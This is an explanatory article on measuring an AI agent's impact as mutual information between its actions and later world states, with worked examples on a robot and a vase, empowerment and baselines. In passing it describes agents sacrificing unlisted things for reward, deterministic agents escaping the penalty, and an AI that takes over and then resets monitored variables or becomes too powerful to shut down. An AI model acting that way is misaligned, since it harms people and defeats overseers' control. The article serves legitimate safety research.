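# Mutual Information Between an Agent's Actions and Later World States as a Measure of Impact

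## Impact penalties, mutual information and the proposal to join them

An impact penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Designers hope that an agent with a badly chosen goal would then do little damage, because it would do little beyond its task. But even moving an arm disturbs the air, so someone has to decide which changes count and how much.

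One proposal defines an agent's impact using information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty in bits. The impact is the number of bits of information that the later state of the world, especially of things far from the agent, provides about what the agent chose to do. If an observer could learn nothing about the agent's choice by looking at the world afterwards, the impact was zero.

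### Why a reward for the task is not enough

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and learns to pick the actions that bring the most reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward only the box's arrival, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since going around it takes longer and the reward doesn't account for vases. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to preserve the rest, so the agent will sacrifice any of it for a tiny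 gain on its task.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small version of the problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent moves around a grid, earning 50 points for reaching a goal cell and losing 1 point per step. A box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box down into a spot where the agent cannot get it out, while a longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent could still put it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. The two standard learning algorithms that the team ran on its environments became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on hidden scores of this kind. This is unsurprising, because the visible reward for the two routes differs only by the points lost on the extra steps.

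Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. Designers can think through the first part fairly well, but the second has to cover everything else that could go wrong. A general penalty on change is a crude but usable substitute for the second part, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, adds that a list of things to protect fails as soon as the system gains the power to affect something the list's writers never thought of. The article expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that "avoid bad effects" lacks, but acknowledges that nobody has yet written that core down.

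The concern persists beyond gridworlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) addresses it for agents that operate software tools, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends an older impact measure with penalties whose strength adjusts during use.

### The penalised objective

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general form as

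U = u − μR.

Here u is the agent's score on its task (filtering spam, say), R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a positive number that sets how much task score is subtracted for each unit of impact. Because u has an upper bound and R has none, no success at the task can outweigh unlimited disruption. For example, if u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 0.1, an agent that can always do nothing and get a total of zero never gains by accepting an R above 10.

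Armstrong and Levinstein thought it unsafe to set μ by starting with a value so large that the agent does nothing and then lowering it until the agent does something useful. The designers might lower μ a million times with no result, and the next step might skip the useful range and make the agent dangerous. In some cases there may be no useful range.

Most proposals for R measure how far the world is from a baseline, meaning what the world would be like if the agent did nothing or if nobody had ever switched it on. To do so, a designer has to choose the variables that describe the world and a distance between one description and another. Amodei and colleagues point out that these choices could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

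### Entropy, mutual information and channels

The information-theoretic version of R needs a few definitions, and coins and light switches are enough to illustrate them.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because anyone who always bets on heads is seldom wrong. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows Z.

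Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y).

Suppose someone sets a light switch by tossing a fair coin. If the lamp always follows the switch, one can infer the switch's position from the lamp, and the two share 1 bit of mutual information. If the wire has come loose, they share none. If the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, they share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Both forms of the equation give the same number, whether one predicts the lamp from the switch or the switch from the lamp.

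Conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | W), is the mutual information between Y and Z for someone who already knows a third variable W, averaged over the values of W. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and lights when the two switches disagree, and a separate coin toss sets each switch. The lower switch and the lamp share 0 bits for someone who cannot see the upper switch and 1 bit for someone who can. A lowercase condition, as in I(A; S′ | s), stands for one known value, so there is no averaging over it. Here A is the agent's action, s is the present state of the world and S′ is the later state.

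Divergence, in full the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far one probability distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence of a two-headed coin from a fair coin is 1 bit, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because a fair coin sometimes lands tails and a two-headed coin never does.

A channel is the rule giving the probability of each later state for each action, p(s′ | a). The unreliable lamp is a channel: with the switch up, it lights with probability 0.9, and with the switch down, with probability 0.1. The rule leaves out how often anybody puts the switch up, and mutual information depends on that as well. (The largest mutual information that any distribution over the actions could produce is the agent's *empowerment*, which Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge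 Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe as a measure of how much influence the environment affords.)

These notions fit together in one identity:

I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) D( p(s′ | a, s) ‖ p(s′ | s) ).

The mutual information between an agent's action and a later state measures how much knowing the action changes a forecast made from the starting point alone, averaged over the actions. In an example from Belikov (2026), *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in the central cell of a grid moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. Each move leads to a different cell, so the later position identifies the action, and the mutual information is 2 bits.

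### The proposal

Let V stand for whichever later variables the designer cares to watch, for example the state of everything outside the room a month from now. The proposal is to set

R = I(A; V | s), and so U = u − μ I(A; V | s).

The weight μ becomes the penalty per bit. For an agent with eight equally likely actions, R can range from 0 bits, when V is the same whatever the agent does, to 3 bits, when the action can be determined exactly from V. To penalize one particular action and outcome, designers can use the term inside the average, log₂ [p(v | a, s) / p(v | s)], which can be negative although its average never is. Belikov adds this term to the reward to make agents seek influence, whereas an impact penalty subtracts it.

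The first advantage of mutual information is that nobody has to list vases, sockets and walls, or teach the agent what people value. Nor does anybody have to define how far a room with a broken vase is from a room with a whole one, because the measure depends only on the probabilities of outcomes. Renaming the outcomes, or measuring the room in inches instead of centimetres, doesn't change the number of bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this property can also be a defect. An assistant that tries to maximise the information a user's behaviour reveals about the user's goal cannot tell a working interface from one rewired to give the wrong result for every goal.

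Mutual information also has an advantage over the simplest distance measure, which penalises any departure from the world's initial state. Amodei and colleagues observed that an agent under such a penalty would resist every source of change, including the weather and other people. Mutual information does not have this fault in the same form. Rain that falls whatever the agent does has 0 bits of mutual information with the agent's choice, so the agent gains nothing by stopping it.

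### Where the idea came from

Stuart Armstrong, who co-proposed U = u − μR, had already described the central intuition in a 2012 forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He reasoned that if a superintelligent machine is pursuing a goal, that goal is the most important thing to know about the future. Conversely, a machine has low impact if facts about it are not especially informative. To make "what if the machine did not exist" precise, he imagined sending its source code down a wire past a random event X that has a small chance of erasing it. For a low-impact machine, the value of X should add little to a forecast compared with all the other evidence. Armstrong did not know how to measure "little", and the post was partly a request for mathematical help.

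He and Benjamin Levinstein went further in the paper, which carries the date 2015 and went online in May 2017. X is now the event that the AI gets switched on, and the section on "the importance of knowing X" starts from the thought that news of a high-impact AI's activation would improve one's forecast of the world far more than a generic fact would. The formula that follows is not in bits. It takes a large set of utility functions (rules that score whole futures) and finds the greatest difference that X makes to the expected value of any of them. A neighbouring section comes closer to information theory: it defines impact by how much data from, say, fifty years later an ideal reasoner would need before noticing that the AI had been on. (As printed, that quantity grows as the AI gets harder to detect, so a penalty would need its inverse.)

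They also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the future with the AI on and the future with it off, but dropped it because it is infinite. The event X has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other, which is the same problem as with the two-headed coin. Mutual information avoids this because it compares the futures after each action with a mixture that contains them, so the divergence for an action of probability p(a) is at most log₂ [1/p(a)].

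*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) restates the 2015 idea with a small change, replacing "the AI is on" with "the agent chose this". In this version, learning that the agent took a certain action, as opposed to doing nothing, should not be especially informative about the future.

The second root is a passage headed "Penalize Influence" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues wanted a cleaning robot to avoid positions from which it could easily do harm. For example, it should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it did not plan to use the water there. They suggested penalising empowerment but also raised several objections to the idea. A year later, Leike and colleagues also warned against penalising empowerment, but suggested targeting only its "destructive" component. As an example, they proposed measuring how many bits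 the agent's actions share with the loss or gain of information (or of "value") between the present state and a later one. They left the formal work to others. Neither root contains exactly the formula above, since the first starts from a switch-on event and the second from empowerment, the most information an agent *could* send out.

Later research on impact mostly pursued other approaches. Lindner and colleagues trace the main line of work from *relative reachability*, which penalises the loss of states the agent could otherwise have reached, to *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of the latter approach, includes the line "Impact isn't quite about information-theoretic empowerment."

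### Information taken in and information put out

Another family of methods also subtracts a mutual information from an agent's reward. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximise total reward minus β I(A; S), where S is the state the agent is in when it acts. This is almost the impact formula, but I(A; S) measures how much the agent's behaviour depends on what it sees. Limiting it, which cognitive scientists call policy compression, models an agent with finite attention that acts from habit unless a situation benefits from a closer look. In Wu and Sims's two grid worlds, agents with simpler policies collected less reward.

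The impact proposal concerns the information that passes from an action to the later state. In empowerment research, *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes this as information that an agent can "inject" into its surroundings. Belikov's example of two rooms shows how it differs from I(A; S), the information that the action carries about the current state. An agent that always turns left in one room and right in the other has a high I(A; S), because the room determines the action. Its I(A; S′ | s) is close to zero, because the outcome reveals nothing new about the action to someone who already knows the room. An agent that ignores its surroundings and tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button has an I(A; S) of zero and, if the button works, an I(A; S′ | s) of one bit.

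### The robot, the box and the vase

In a simplified version of the box-moving example, the robot faces the vase with the box in its arms and has two actions, *around* and *through*. Delivering the box earns 10 points and the detour loses 1, so *through* earns 10 and *around* earns 9. The later variable V is the condition of the vase an hour afterwards, which is whole if the robot went around and broken if it went through. With no penalty, the robot breaks the vase because going through earns one more point.

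Policy compression would make matters worse. Suppose the vase stands in the path on half of all days. A robot that looks first and steps aside only when the vase is there takes in 1 bit of information, while a robot that walks straight ahead every day takes in none and breaks the vase.

For the impact penalty, suppose the robot chooses its route by tossing a fair coin on a day when the vase is in the way. Inspecting the vase reduces the uncertainty about the route from 1 bit to zero, so I(A; V | s) = 1 bit. Other probabilities for the two routes would give a different value.

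## The probabilities assigned to the agent's choices

Computing I(A; V | s) requires the channel p(v | a, s) and the action probabilities p(a). The channel is a fact about the room, such as how often a vase survives when a robot walks into it. The action probabilities are harder to determine, because the robot takes only one route and facts about the room don't determine how likely it was to take the other.

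The probabilities could come from the agent's own policy, the rule by which it picks actions. They could also come from a convention that gives every action equal weight, or from whichever distribution makes the mutual information largest. Another option is to ignore individual actions and use the probability that the AI was on at all. The probabilities could also reflect the uncertainty of an outside observer who doesn't know the agent's plan. These choices can give very different scores to the same robot breaking the same vase.

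This worked example adds noise to the earlier case of the robot and the vase. The vase breaks with probability 0.99 if the robot goes through. It breaks with probability 0.01 if the robot goes around it or if there is no robot, because the household cat might knock it over.

### The agent's own policy

The most literal reading of p(a) is how often the agent actually picks each action. If the robot chooses its route by tossing a fair coin, the vase breaks half the time, so the vase's condition has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the route still has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the vase, because of the cat and because the vase occasionally survives the robot. The mutual information is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits.

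Now suppose the robot always goes through. Anyone who knows its policy already knows the route, so they can learn nothing more about it from the vase. The entropy of the vase's condition is 0.08 bits with or without knowledge of the route, so the mutual information is zero. A robot that walks into the vase every day therefore gets the same impact score as one that goes around it every day. The scores in between are also symmetrical. For example, a robot that goes through on one day in a hundred scores 0.06 bits, the same as one that goes through on 99.

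Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes mutual information as combining the variety of outcomes an agent can achieve with its control over them. The robot that always goes through has control but no variety, so the mutual information is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this result for long sequences of behaviour, using directed information, a form of mutual information for actions that respond to earlier observations. If a person pursues a known goal by a deterministic rule, their actions generate no directed information, however much they accomplish. This is the typical case, because rational pursuit of a goal tends towards deterministic rules.

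An impact penalty based on this measure therefore doesn't change which policy is best. A robot that always takes the same route incurs no penalty, so it does best by always taking the route that earns the most task points. In the example, *through* earns 10 points and *around* earns 9, so always going through gives a total of 10 − 0 = 10, and no mixture of the routes can beat that, however large μ is.

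The penalty could still matter while the robot is learning, though perhaps not as its designers intended. Suppose that μ is 5 points per bit, and that a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the probability of going through to raise the total score. A robot that starts by going through less than about 46% of the time will learn to always go around, and one that starts above that figure will learn to always go through. The penalty discourages mixing the two routes, so it entrenches the robot's initial habit.

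### What a baseline adds

To charge the predictable robot for the vase, a designer has to compare its results with something other than its own habits. Let q(v) be a baseline distribution, the probabilities of the later states if the robot did nothing. A reasonable penalty is then the divergence of the outcome from the baseline, averaged over the robot's actions. With the fixed starting state s left out of the notation, this is

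Σ p(a) D( p(v | a) ‖ q(v) ) = Σ p(a) p(v | a) log₂ [ p(v | a) / q(v) ],

where the right-hand sum runs over both actions and outcomes. Let p(v) = Σ p(a) p(v | a) be the average outcome, that is, the forecast of someone who knows the robot's policy but not today's route. The ratio inside the logarithm splits in two:

p(v | a) / q(v) = [ p(v | a) / p(v) ] × [ p(v) / q(v) ].

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging log₂ [p(v | a) / p(v)] over actions and outcomes gives the mutual information, by the identity in the previous section. The other logarithm, log₂ [p(v) / q(v)], doesn't depend on the action, so averaging it over the actions leaves the divergence of the average outcome from the baseline. Hence

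Σ p(a) D( p(v | a) ‖ q(v) ) = I(A; V) + D( p(v) ‖ q(v) ).

For the vase, the baseline q gives a breakage probability of 0.01. Going around has a divergence of 0 from q, and going through has a divergence of 0.98 × log₂ 99 = 6.50 bits. A robot that chooses each route half the time averages 3.25 bits. Of this, 0.92 bits is mutual information and 2.33 bits is the divergence between the average outcome (a vase that breaks half the time) and q. For a robot that always goes through, the mutual information is 0 and the divergence of the average outcome from q is 6.50 bits.

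| Share of days on which the robot goes through | Mutual information | Divergence of the average outcome from the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 2.33 | 3.25 |
| 75% | 0.74 | 4.13 | 4.87 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 6.37 | 6.43 |
| 100% | 0 | 6.50 | 6.50 |

The total rises steadily with the number of collisions, while the mutual information rises and then falls. Mutual information omits the distance between the world as the agent usually leaves it and the world without the agent. With a penalty on the total, any μ above about 0.154 points per bit would make the robot give up the extra point and go around.

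Information theorists call the identity the golden formula. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) credits it to a textbook by Csiszár and Körner. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) states it as a minimum: mutual information is the smallest average divergence from any reference distribution, and the average outcome distribution achieves that minimum. An impact penalty based on mutual information therefore uses the baseline most favourable to the agent.

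However, the extra term is very sensitive to rare events in the baseline. If the cat breaks the vase one time in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, the penalty for always going through roughly doubles, from 6.50 to 13.07 bits, although the robot does the same damage. The mutual information for the coin-tossing robot barely changes, from 0.92 to 0.96 bits. If the vase could never break without the robot, the penalty would be infinite.

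Someone also has to choose the baseline q. Naiff and Goel discuss three options: the state of the world when the agent was first switched on, the world in which the agent never acted, and the world in which it stops acting from now on. An agent compared with a world in which it never acted has a reason to reverse its past effects, even where people have since come to depend on them. If the baseline is stopping now, a self-driving car halfway round a bend is compared with a car that crashes, so normal steering diverges from the baseline by many bits. Mutual information computed under the agent's own policy requires no such choice, which is a large part of its appeal, but it gives a score of zero to anything the agent does reliably.

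### Equal weight for every action

A designer could instead give each available action the same probability, regardless of how often the agent takes it. The mutual information then measures how well one could tell the actions apart by their results if the agent picked at random. For the two routes, it is 0.92 bits.

The answer depends on how the designers list the actions. If they distinguish three ways of going around (left, right, and back through the hall) from the single way of going through, the robot has four actions, one of which breaks the vase, and the information falls to 0.74 bits. With 99 harmless routes and one destructive one, it falls to 0.06 bits, even though the vase is no safer.

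Actions that do nothing distort the figure in the same way. An agent in a dead end of a maze, for example, can stay put or move north, south, east or west. Three of the moves run into walls, so four of the five actions leave it where it is. With equal weights on the five actions, the later position provides 0.72 bits about the action. It would provide 1 bit if the agent brought about the two possible results equally often.

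Equal weights also produce odd results when a designer tries to penalize a particular action. A natural penalty is the divergence of that action's outcome from the average outcome. With one careful route and one careless route, the vase breaks half the time on average, and both routes are equally far from that average, so each gets a penalty of 0.92 bits. With three careful routes around the vase and one careless route through it, each careful route gets 0.36 bits and the careless one gets 1.88. The robot would then have a reason to go around, but only because the designers happened to list more harmless options than harmful ones, which makes the list of actions an accidental baseline.

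### The most information any distribution could produce

Empowerment removes the dependence on the list. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's sensor reading n steps later. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences, so it depends only on the channel.

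The three researchers wanted a general-purpose goal for organisms and robots that have no specific task, not a way to limit machines. They took the idea partly from the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is usually better off. An animal or robot that seeks high empowerment keeps its options open.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define the quantity by imagining an agent with "free will" that could perform any sequence of actions. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell". They attach the actions to a source of randomness that is independent of everything else, so any dependence between that source and the sensor must have come through the actions. This is a form of intervention, since it cuts the actions off from their usual causes. The distribution that maximises the mutual information is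 used only for calculation. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, even an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't act according to this distribution, but works out how it could affect the world without taking all those actions.

If each action sequence has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. The agent in the dead end can finish in two places, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In an open part of the maze it can finish in five places, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Listing an action twice doesn't change empowerment, because the maximising distribution can split the same probability between the copies. For the vase, the maximum is 0.92 bits whether there is one way around or 99.

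Klyubin and his co-authors measured empowerment only at the agent's own sensors, which matters for anyone who wants to subtract it from a reward. In their example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but if the person never perceives the result, the neuron adds nothing to their empowerment. By the same definition, a robot that breaks a vase behind its back and never finds out had no empowerment over the vase. An impact penalty needs to use the state of the world instead of the sensor reading. The 2005 paper allows this, because the endpoint can be any function of the variables that come after the action.

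Empowerment is a property of the robot's situation rather than of its choice. The robot in front of the vase has 0.92 bits of empowerment whichever route it then takes. Splitting this figure between the actions doesn't help either. The standard procedure for finding the maximum, which Salge and colleagues describe, raises the probability of actions whose outcomes are far from the average outcome, and it settles when all the actions still in use are equally far from it. The careful and careless routes therefore count as equally informative at the maximum. A penalty on empowerment can discourage a robot from approaching the vase, much as Amodei and colleagues wanted to keep a bucket of water away from electronics, but it cannot make the robot walk around the vase once it is there.

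### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

Since empowerment depends only on the channel, the result depends heavily on whose account of the channel is used in the calculation. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish three kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the environment's real transition probabilities and measures the control an agent could have in principle. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities, so it measures the control the agent thinks it has. True empowerment would be what the agent can actually do, given both its mistaken beliefs and its goals. They have no working definition of true empowerment and don't try to compute it.

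The gap between objective and subjective empowerment could be dangerous when empowerment is used as a penalty. A robot that wrongly believes the vase is rubber, and so expects the same result from either route, has 0 bits of subjective empowerment over the vase but 0.92 bits of objective empowerment. A penalty based on the robot's beliefs would not penalize it for standing there. Designers would prefer the objective figure, but Wilson and colleagues note that researchers usually know the real probabilities only in small simulated environments.

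The 2008 paper by Klyubin and his co-authors also uses "objective" and "subjective", but for a different distinction. In that paper, an objective calculation has access to the actual state of the world, while a subjective one has only the agent's history of sensor readings. An agent could have perfectly accurate beliefs and still lack information about the present state. In the staircase lamp example from the previous section, someone at the lower switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if they can see the upper switch and none if they can't. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment never falls when the agent knows more about the state it is in.

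Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a small T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, placed at random, and a cue at the bottom shows which arm has the cheese. The agent has three actions (go left, go right, visit the cue) and cannot leave an arm once it enters. The team gives it correct beliefs about how the maze works.

At the start, going left and going right each lead to cheese or shock with equal probability, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it enters an arm, every later action has the same result, so its empowerment is zero. If it visits the cue instead, it learns where the cheese is, so all three actions have different predictable results and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

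The team calls these figures *potential* empowerment because they all assume that the agent is free to choose any action. *Actual* empowerment takes the agent's preferences into account. In an example the team borrows from Polani, a footballer with the ball has a lot of potential influence over where it goes next, but in front of an open goal the desire to score leaves only one option. An agent that loves cheese will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout. The robot that always goes through the vase has zero actual empowerment for the same reason.

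Neither version measures what an agent has done. Potential empowerment is the same for the robot that breaks the vase and the robot that spares it, and actual empowerment is zero for both.

### The AI on and the AI off

The comparison in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* offers a way to tell these two robots apart. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the future in which an AI comes on with the future in which it never does. To turn this into mutual information, let X be a variable with two values, *on* with probability π and *off* with probability 1 − π. Write P for the distribution of the later variables V if the AI is on, Q for their distribution if it is off, and M = πP + (1 − π)Q for the mixture. Then

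I(X; V) = π D(P ‖ M) + (1 − π) D(Q ‖ M).

This is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares each distribution with a weighted average of the two. Its value is never more than 1 bit, because it cannot exceed the entropy of X, and X has only two values.

With π = ½, the robot that always goes through scores 0.92 bits, because one can almost always tell from the vase whether the robot was on. The robot that always goes around scores zero, because it has no effect on the vase. Measuring information about whether an agent is present, rather than which action it takes, adds the missing baseline to the mixture.

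The problem is with π. Armstrong and Levinstein want the probability of *on* to be almost 1, with a tiny chance that the activation signal fails to get through. They note that people who have built an AI will want to use it. π hardly matters for their purposes, because they compare probabilities conditional on each case, and those don't depend on how likely the cases are.

Mutual information depends on π and shrinks towards zero as *on* becomes certain because, as with the predictable robot, an observer who is already sure that the AI is on can learn nothing more about whether it is. For the robot that always goes through, it is 0.92 bits at π = 0.5, 0.06 at π = 0.99 and 0.006 at π = 0.999. It can never exceed the entropy of X. If the signal fails one time in a million, that entropy is about 0.00002 bits, so nothing the AI did could score more than that, even if it destroyed the world.

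One remedy is to set π = ½ by convention, whatever the real chance of a failed signal. Another is to divide the information by 1 − π, the probability of *off*, to offset the shrinkage. As π approaches 1, the rescaled quantity approaches the ordinary divergence D(Q ‖ P), which is a usable 6.50 bits for the vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein found that the ordinary divergence was infinite, because they compared complete descriptions of worlds, which include whether the AI was turned on. An AI that was turned on and then sat idle forever would have the same infinite divergence as one that rebuilt the planet.

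They suggested trying other measures that have an upper limit, but left open whether those would work. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has such a limit, but using it would not be enough. If V included the AI's own power light, every AI would score the full entropy of X, even an idle one. V must therefore exclude anything that directly records the switch. Armstrong and Levinstein make the same point about their own list of world variables, which could include a whole county's electricity consumption but not the AI's. They would also put the AI in a sealed box, chiefly so that nobody outside could see whether it was running. Any visible difference would then have to come from the AI's decisions and not from its existence.

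The general formula U = u − μR relies on R having no upper limit, but here R can't exceed 1 bit. If the task score is between 0 and 1 and μ = 0.1, the penalty can't exceed 0.1, which an agent might accept for a higher task score. Setting μ above 1 would fix that, but once V makes it obvious that the AI was on, further damage would still not increase the penalty.

The other problem is that if the signal failed, the operators would probably try to turn the AI on again, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. The *off* future would then contain the same AI, running slightly later, and would closely resemble the *on* future, so a very disruptive AI could get a low score. They thought existing proposals for making an AI disregard attempts to turn it on again might be adapted to deal with this.

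### An observer who does not know the plan

The probabilities could also describe somebody's ignorance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take this approach in studying how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. They put a probability on each possible goal and treat those probabilities as the beliefs of whoever would infer the goal from the events. The probabilities may express a designer's ignorance or be frequencies from records of many past interactions.

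For the robot, p(a) is then the probability that an observer assigns to each route. An observer who considers the two routes equally likely expects to learn 0.92 bits about the route by inspecting the vase, even if the robot is completely deterministic. This interpretation avoids automatically assigning zero impact to deterministic agents, and it matches the ordinary sense in which a broken vase is evidence of what happened.

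The score now varies with the observer. Someone who has watched the robot go through the vase's spot on 99 days out of 100 expects to learn only 0.06 bits, and the programmer who wrote its code expects to learn nothing. If the designers update the observer's probabilities as evidence comes in, a robot known for breaking vases will receive a smaller penalty for each new one. They could avoid this by fixing a single observer in advance, such as someone who knows the robot's job but has never seen it work. The scores would then be stable, but they would depend partly on how the designers imagine this person and on which plans the person considers possible. With N possible plans, the information can't exceed log₂ N bits, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable kinds of behaviour, the limit is 1 bit.

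The mutual information can't exceed empowerment, whatever probabilities the observer assigns to the agent's actions, because empowerment is the maximum over all distributions of actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured the gap in 1,000 random simulated environments with 50 states each. A person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which could be their goal. The person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal, and the observer thought all five goals equally likely. On average, the outcome provided 0.497 bits of information about the person's action, while empowerment was 0.585 bits.

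The two measures ranked the states similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, but gave the same state the highest score in only 57.8% of the environments. The environments favoured agreement because every outcome mattered to some goal. In a world with many variables that are irrelevant to every plan, such as the positions of dust particles, empowerment can be large while the observer learns nothing about the plan. An agent penalised for empowerment could therefore avoid quite different situations from an agent penalised for the information an observer is expected to gain.

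## The later variables: noise, chaos and distance

Every score for the robot so far has depended on one later variable, the condition of the vase. Choosing the vase in advance means the designer still has to list the objects to protect, which an impact penalty should make unnecessary. Letting V be the complete later state of the world, down to the position of every dust particle, doesn't solve this, because every action then gets the same score.

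### The complete state of the world

As far as anyone knows, the microscopic laws of physics are reversible. Two different states of a closed system never turn into the same later state, so the complete state of the world now determines what it was an hour ago. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the host Daniel Filan makes this point about many-worlds quantum mechanics, a deterministic interpretation of quantum theory. Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, replies that many chaotic systems have the same property.

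At the moment the robot acts, the state of the world in which it goes around the vase differs from the one in which it goes through. Someone with the complete later state and unlimited computing power could run the laws backwards and work out the route. No uncertainty about the action remains, so H(A | S′) = 0 and

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′) = H(A).

When only one action could have led to each later state s′, the score is the highest that the action probabilities allow, whatever the actions are. The term for a single action, log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], becomes log₂ [1/p(a)]. With equal weights, an agent gets the same penalty for waving an arm as for burning down the house. If the probabilities come from the agent's own policy, the penalty depends only on how unpredictable the agent is.

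Arbital describes the same failure without the mathematics. Twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually exert tiny forces on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If any influence at all counts as impact, every action has the maximum impact, and the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. Arbital warns that this failure could appear late in an AI's development. During training, the AI might have a crude model of the world in which most of its actions don't affect most things, so the penalty would seem to work. It might learn better physics only after it had become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

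Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low impact. Switching on an AI rearranges particles, and the differences grow with time. But it matters little if the atoms that make up the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been.

### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining means describing the world by a limited set of large-scale variables and ignoring finer detail, so many different microscopic states share one description. Wentworth says in the interview that the many-to-one step is from a system's state to somebody's observations, not from its present state to its future state. Information about an action can be lost from the description even though it remains in the world.

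The general rule is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on the action A only through Y, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; Y).

Nobody can learn more about the robot's route from a photograph of the room than from the room itself, however cleverly they analyse the photograph.

Under the heading "Twenty billion questions", Armstrong and Levinstein propose a version of coarse-graining that would describe each possible world by the values of millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values count as the same. Nobody has to measure these quantities, because the AI estimates how its actions would affect them. The definitions can also be rough. For example, the stock exchange figures could be whatever signal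 comes down a particular wire. The purpose is to make it impossible for an AI to gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. An AI that had already taken over could set them all to their expected values, so the penalty has to stop it before then.

Their penalty compares the probability of each possible set of values with the AI on and with it off, and takes the largest difference. With billions of variables, almost every set is extremely improbable in both cases. The largest difference could therefore be tiny even if the two futures had nothing in common. Mutual information avoids this problem because it adds up the differences over all the sets.

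However, mutual information has its own difficulty with billions of variables. The variable that Armstrong and Levinstein do allow is a county's electricity consumption. For example, an AI might choose with equal probability between two plans, one of which uses 1 kilowatt more than the other. If the county's consumption follows a bell curve around its forecast, with a standard deviation of 10,000 kilowatts, the consumption figure provides about two billionths of a bit about the plan. If the plans differed by 10,000 kilowatts, it would provide 0.16 bits. For small differences, the information grows with the square of the difference, so noise hides minor effects very well.

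But the evidence from many variables adds up. If the choice of plan shifts each of a billion variables by the same tiny fraction of its own noise, and the noise is independent across variables, an observer who saw all of them would gain about 0.8 bits about the choice, which is most of what there is to learn about it. The more detailed the description, the closer the score comes to that of the complete microscopic state.

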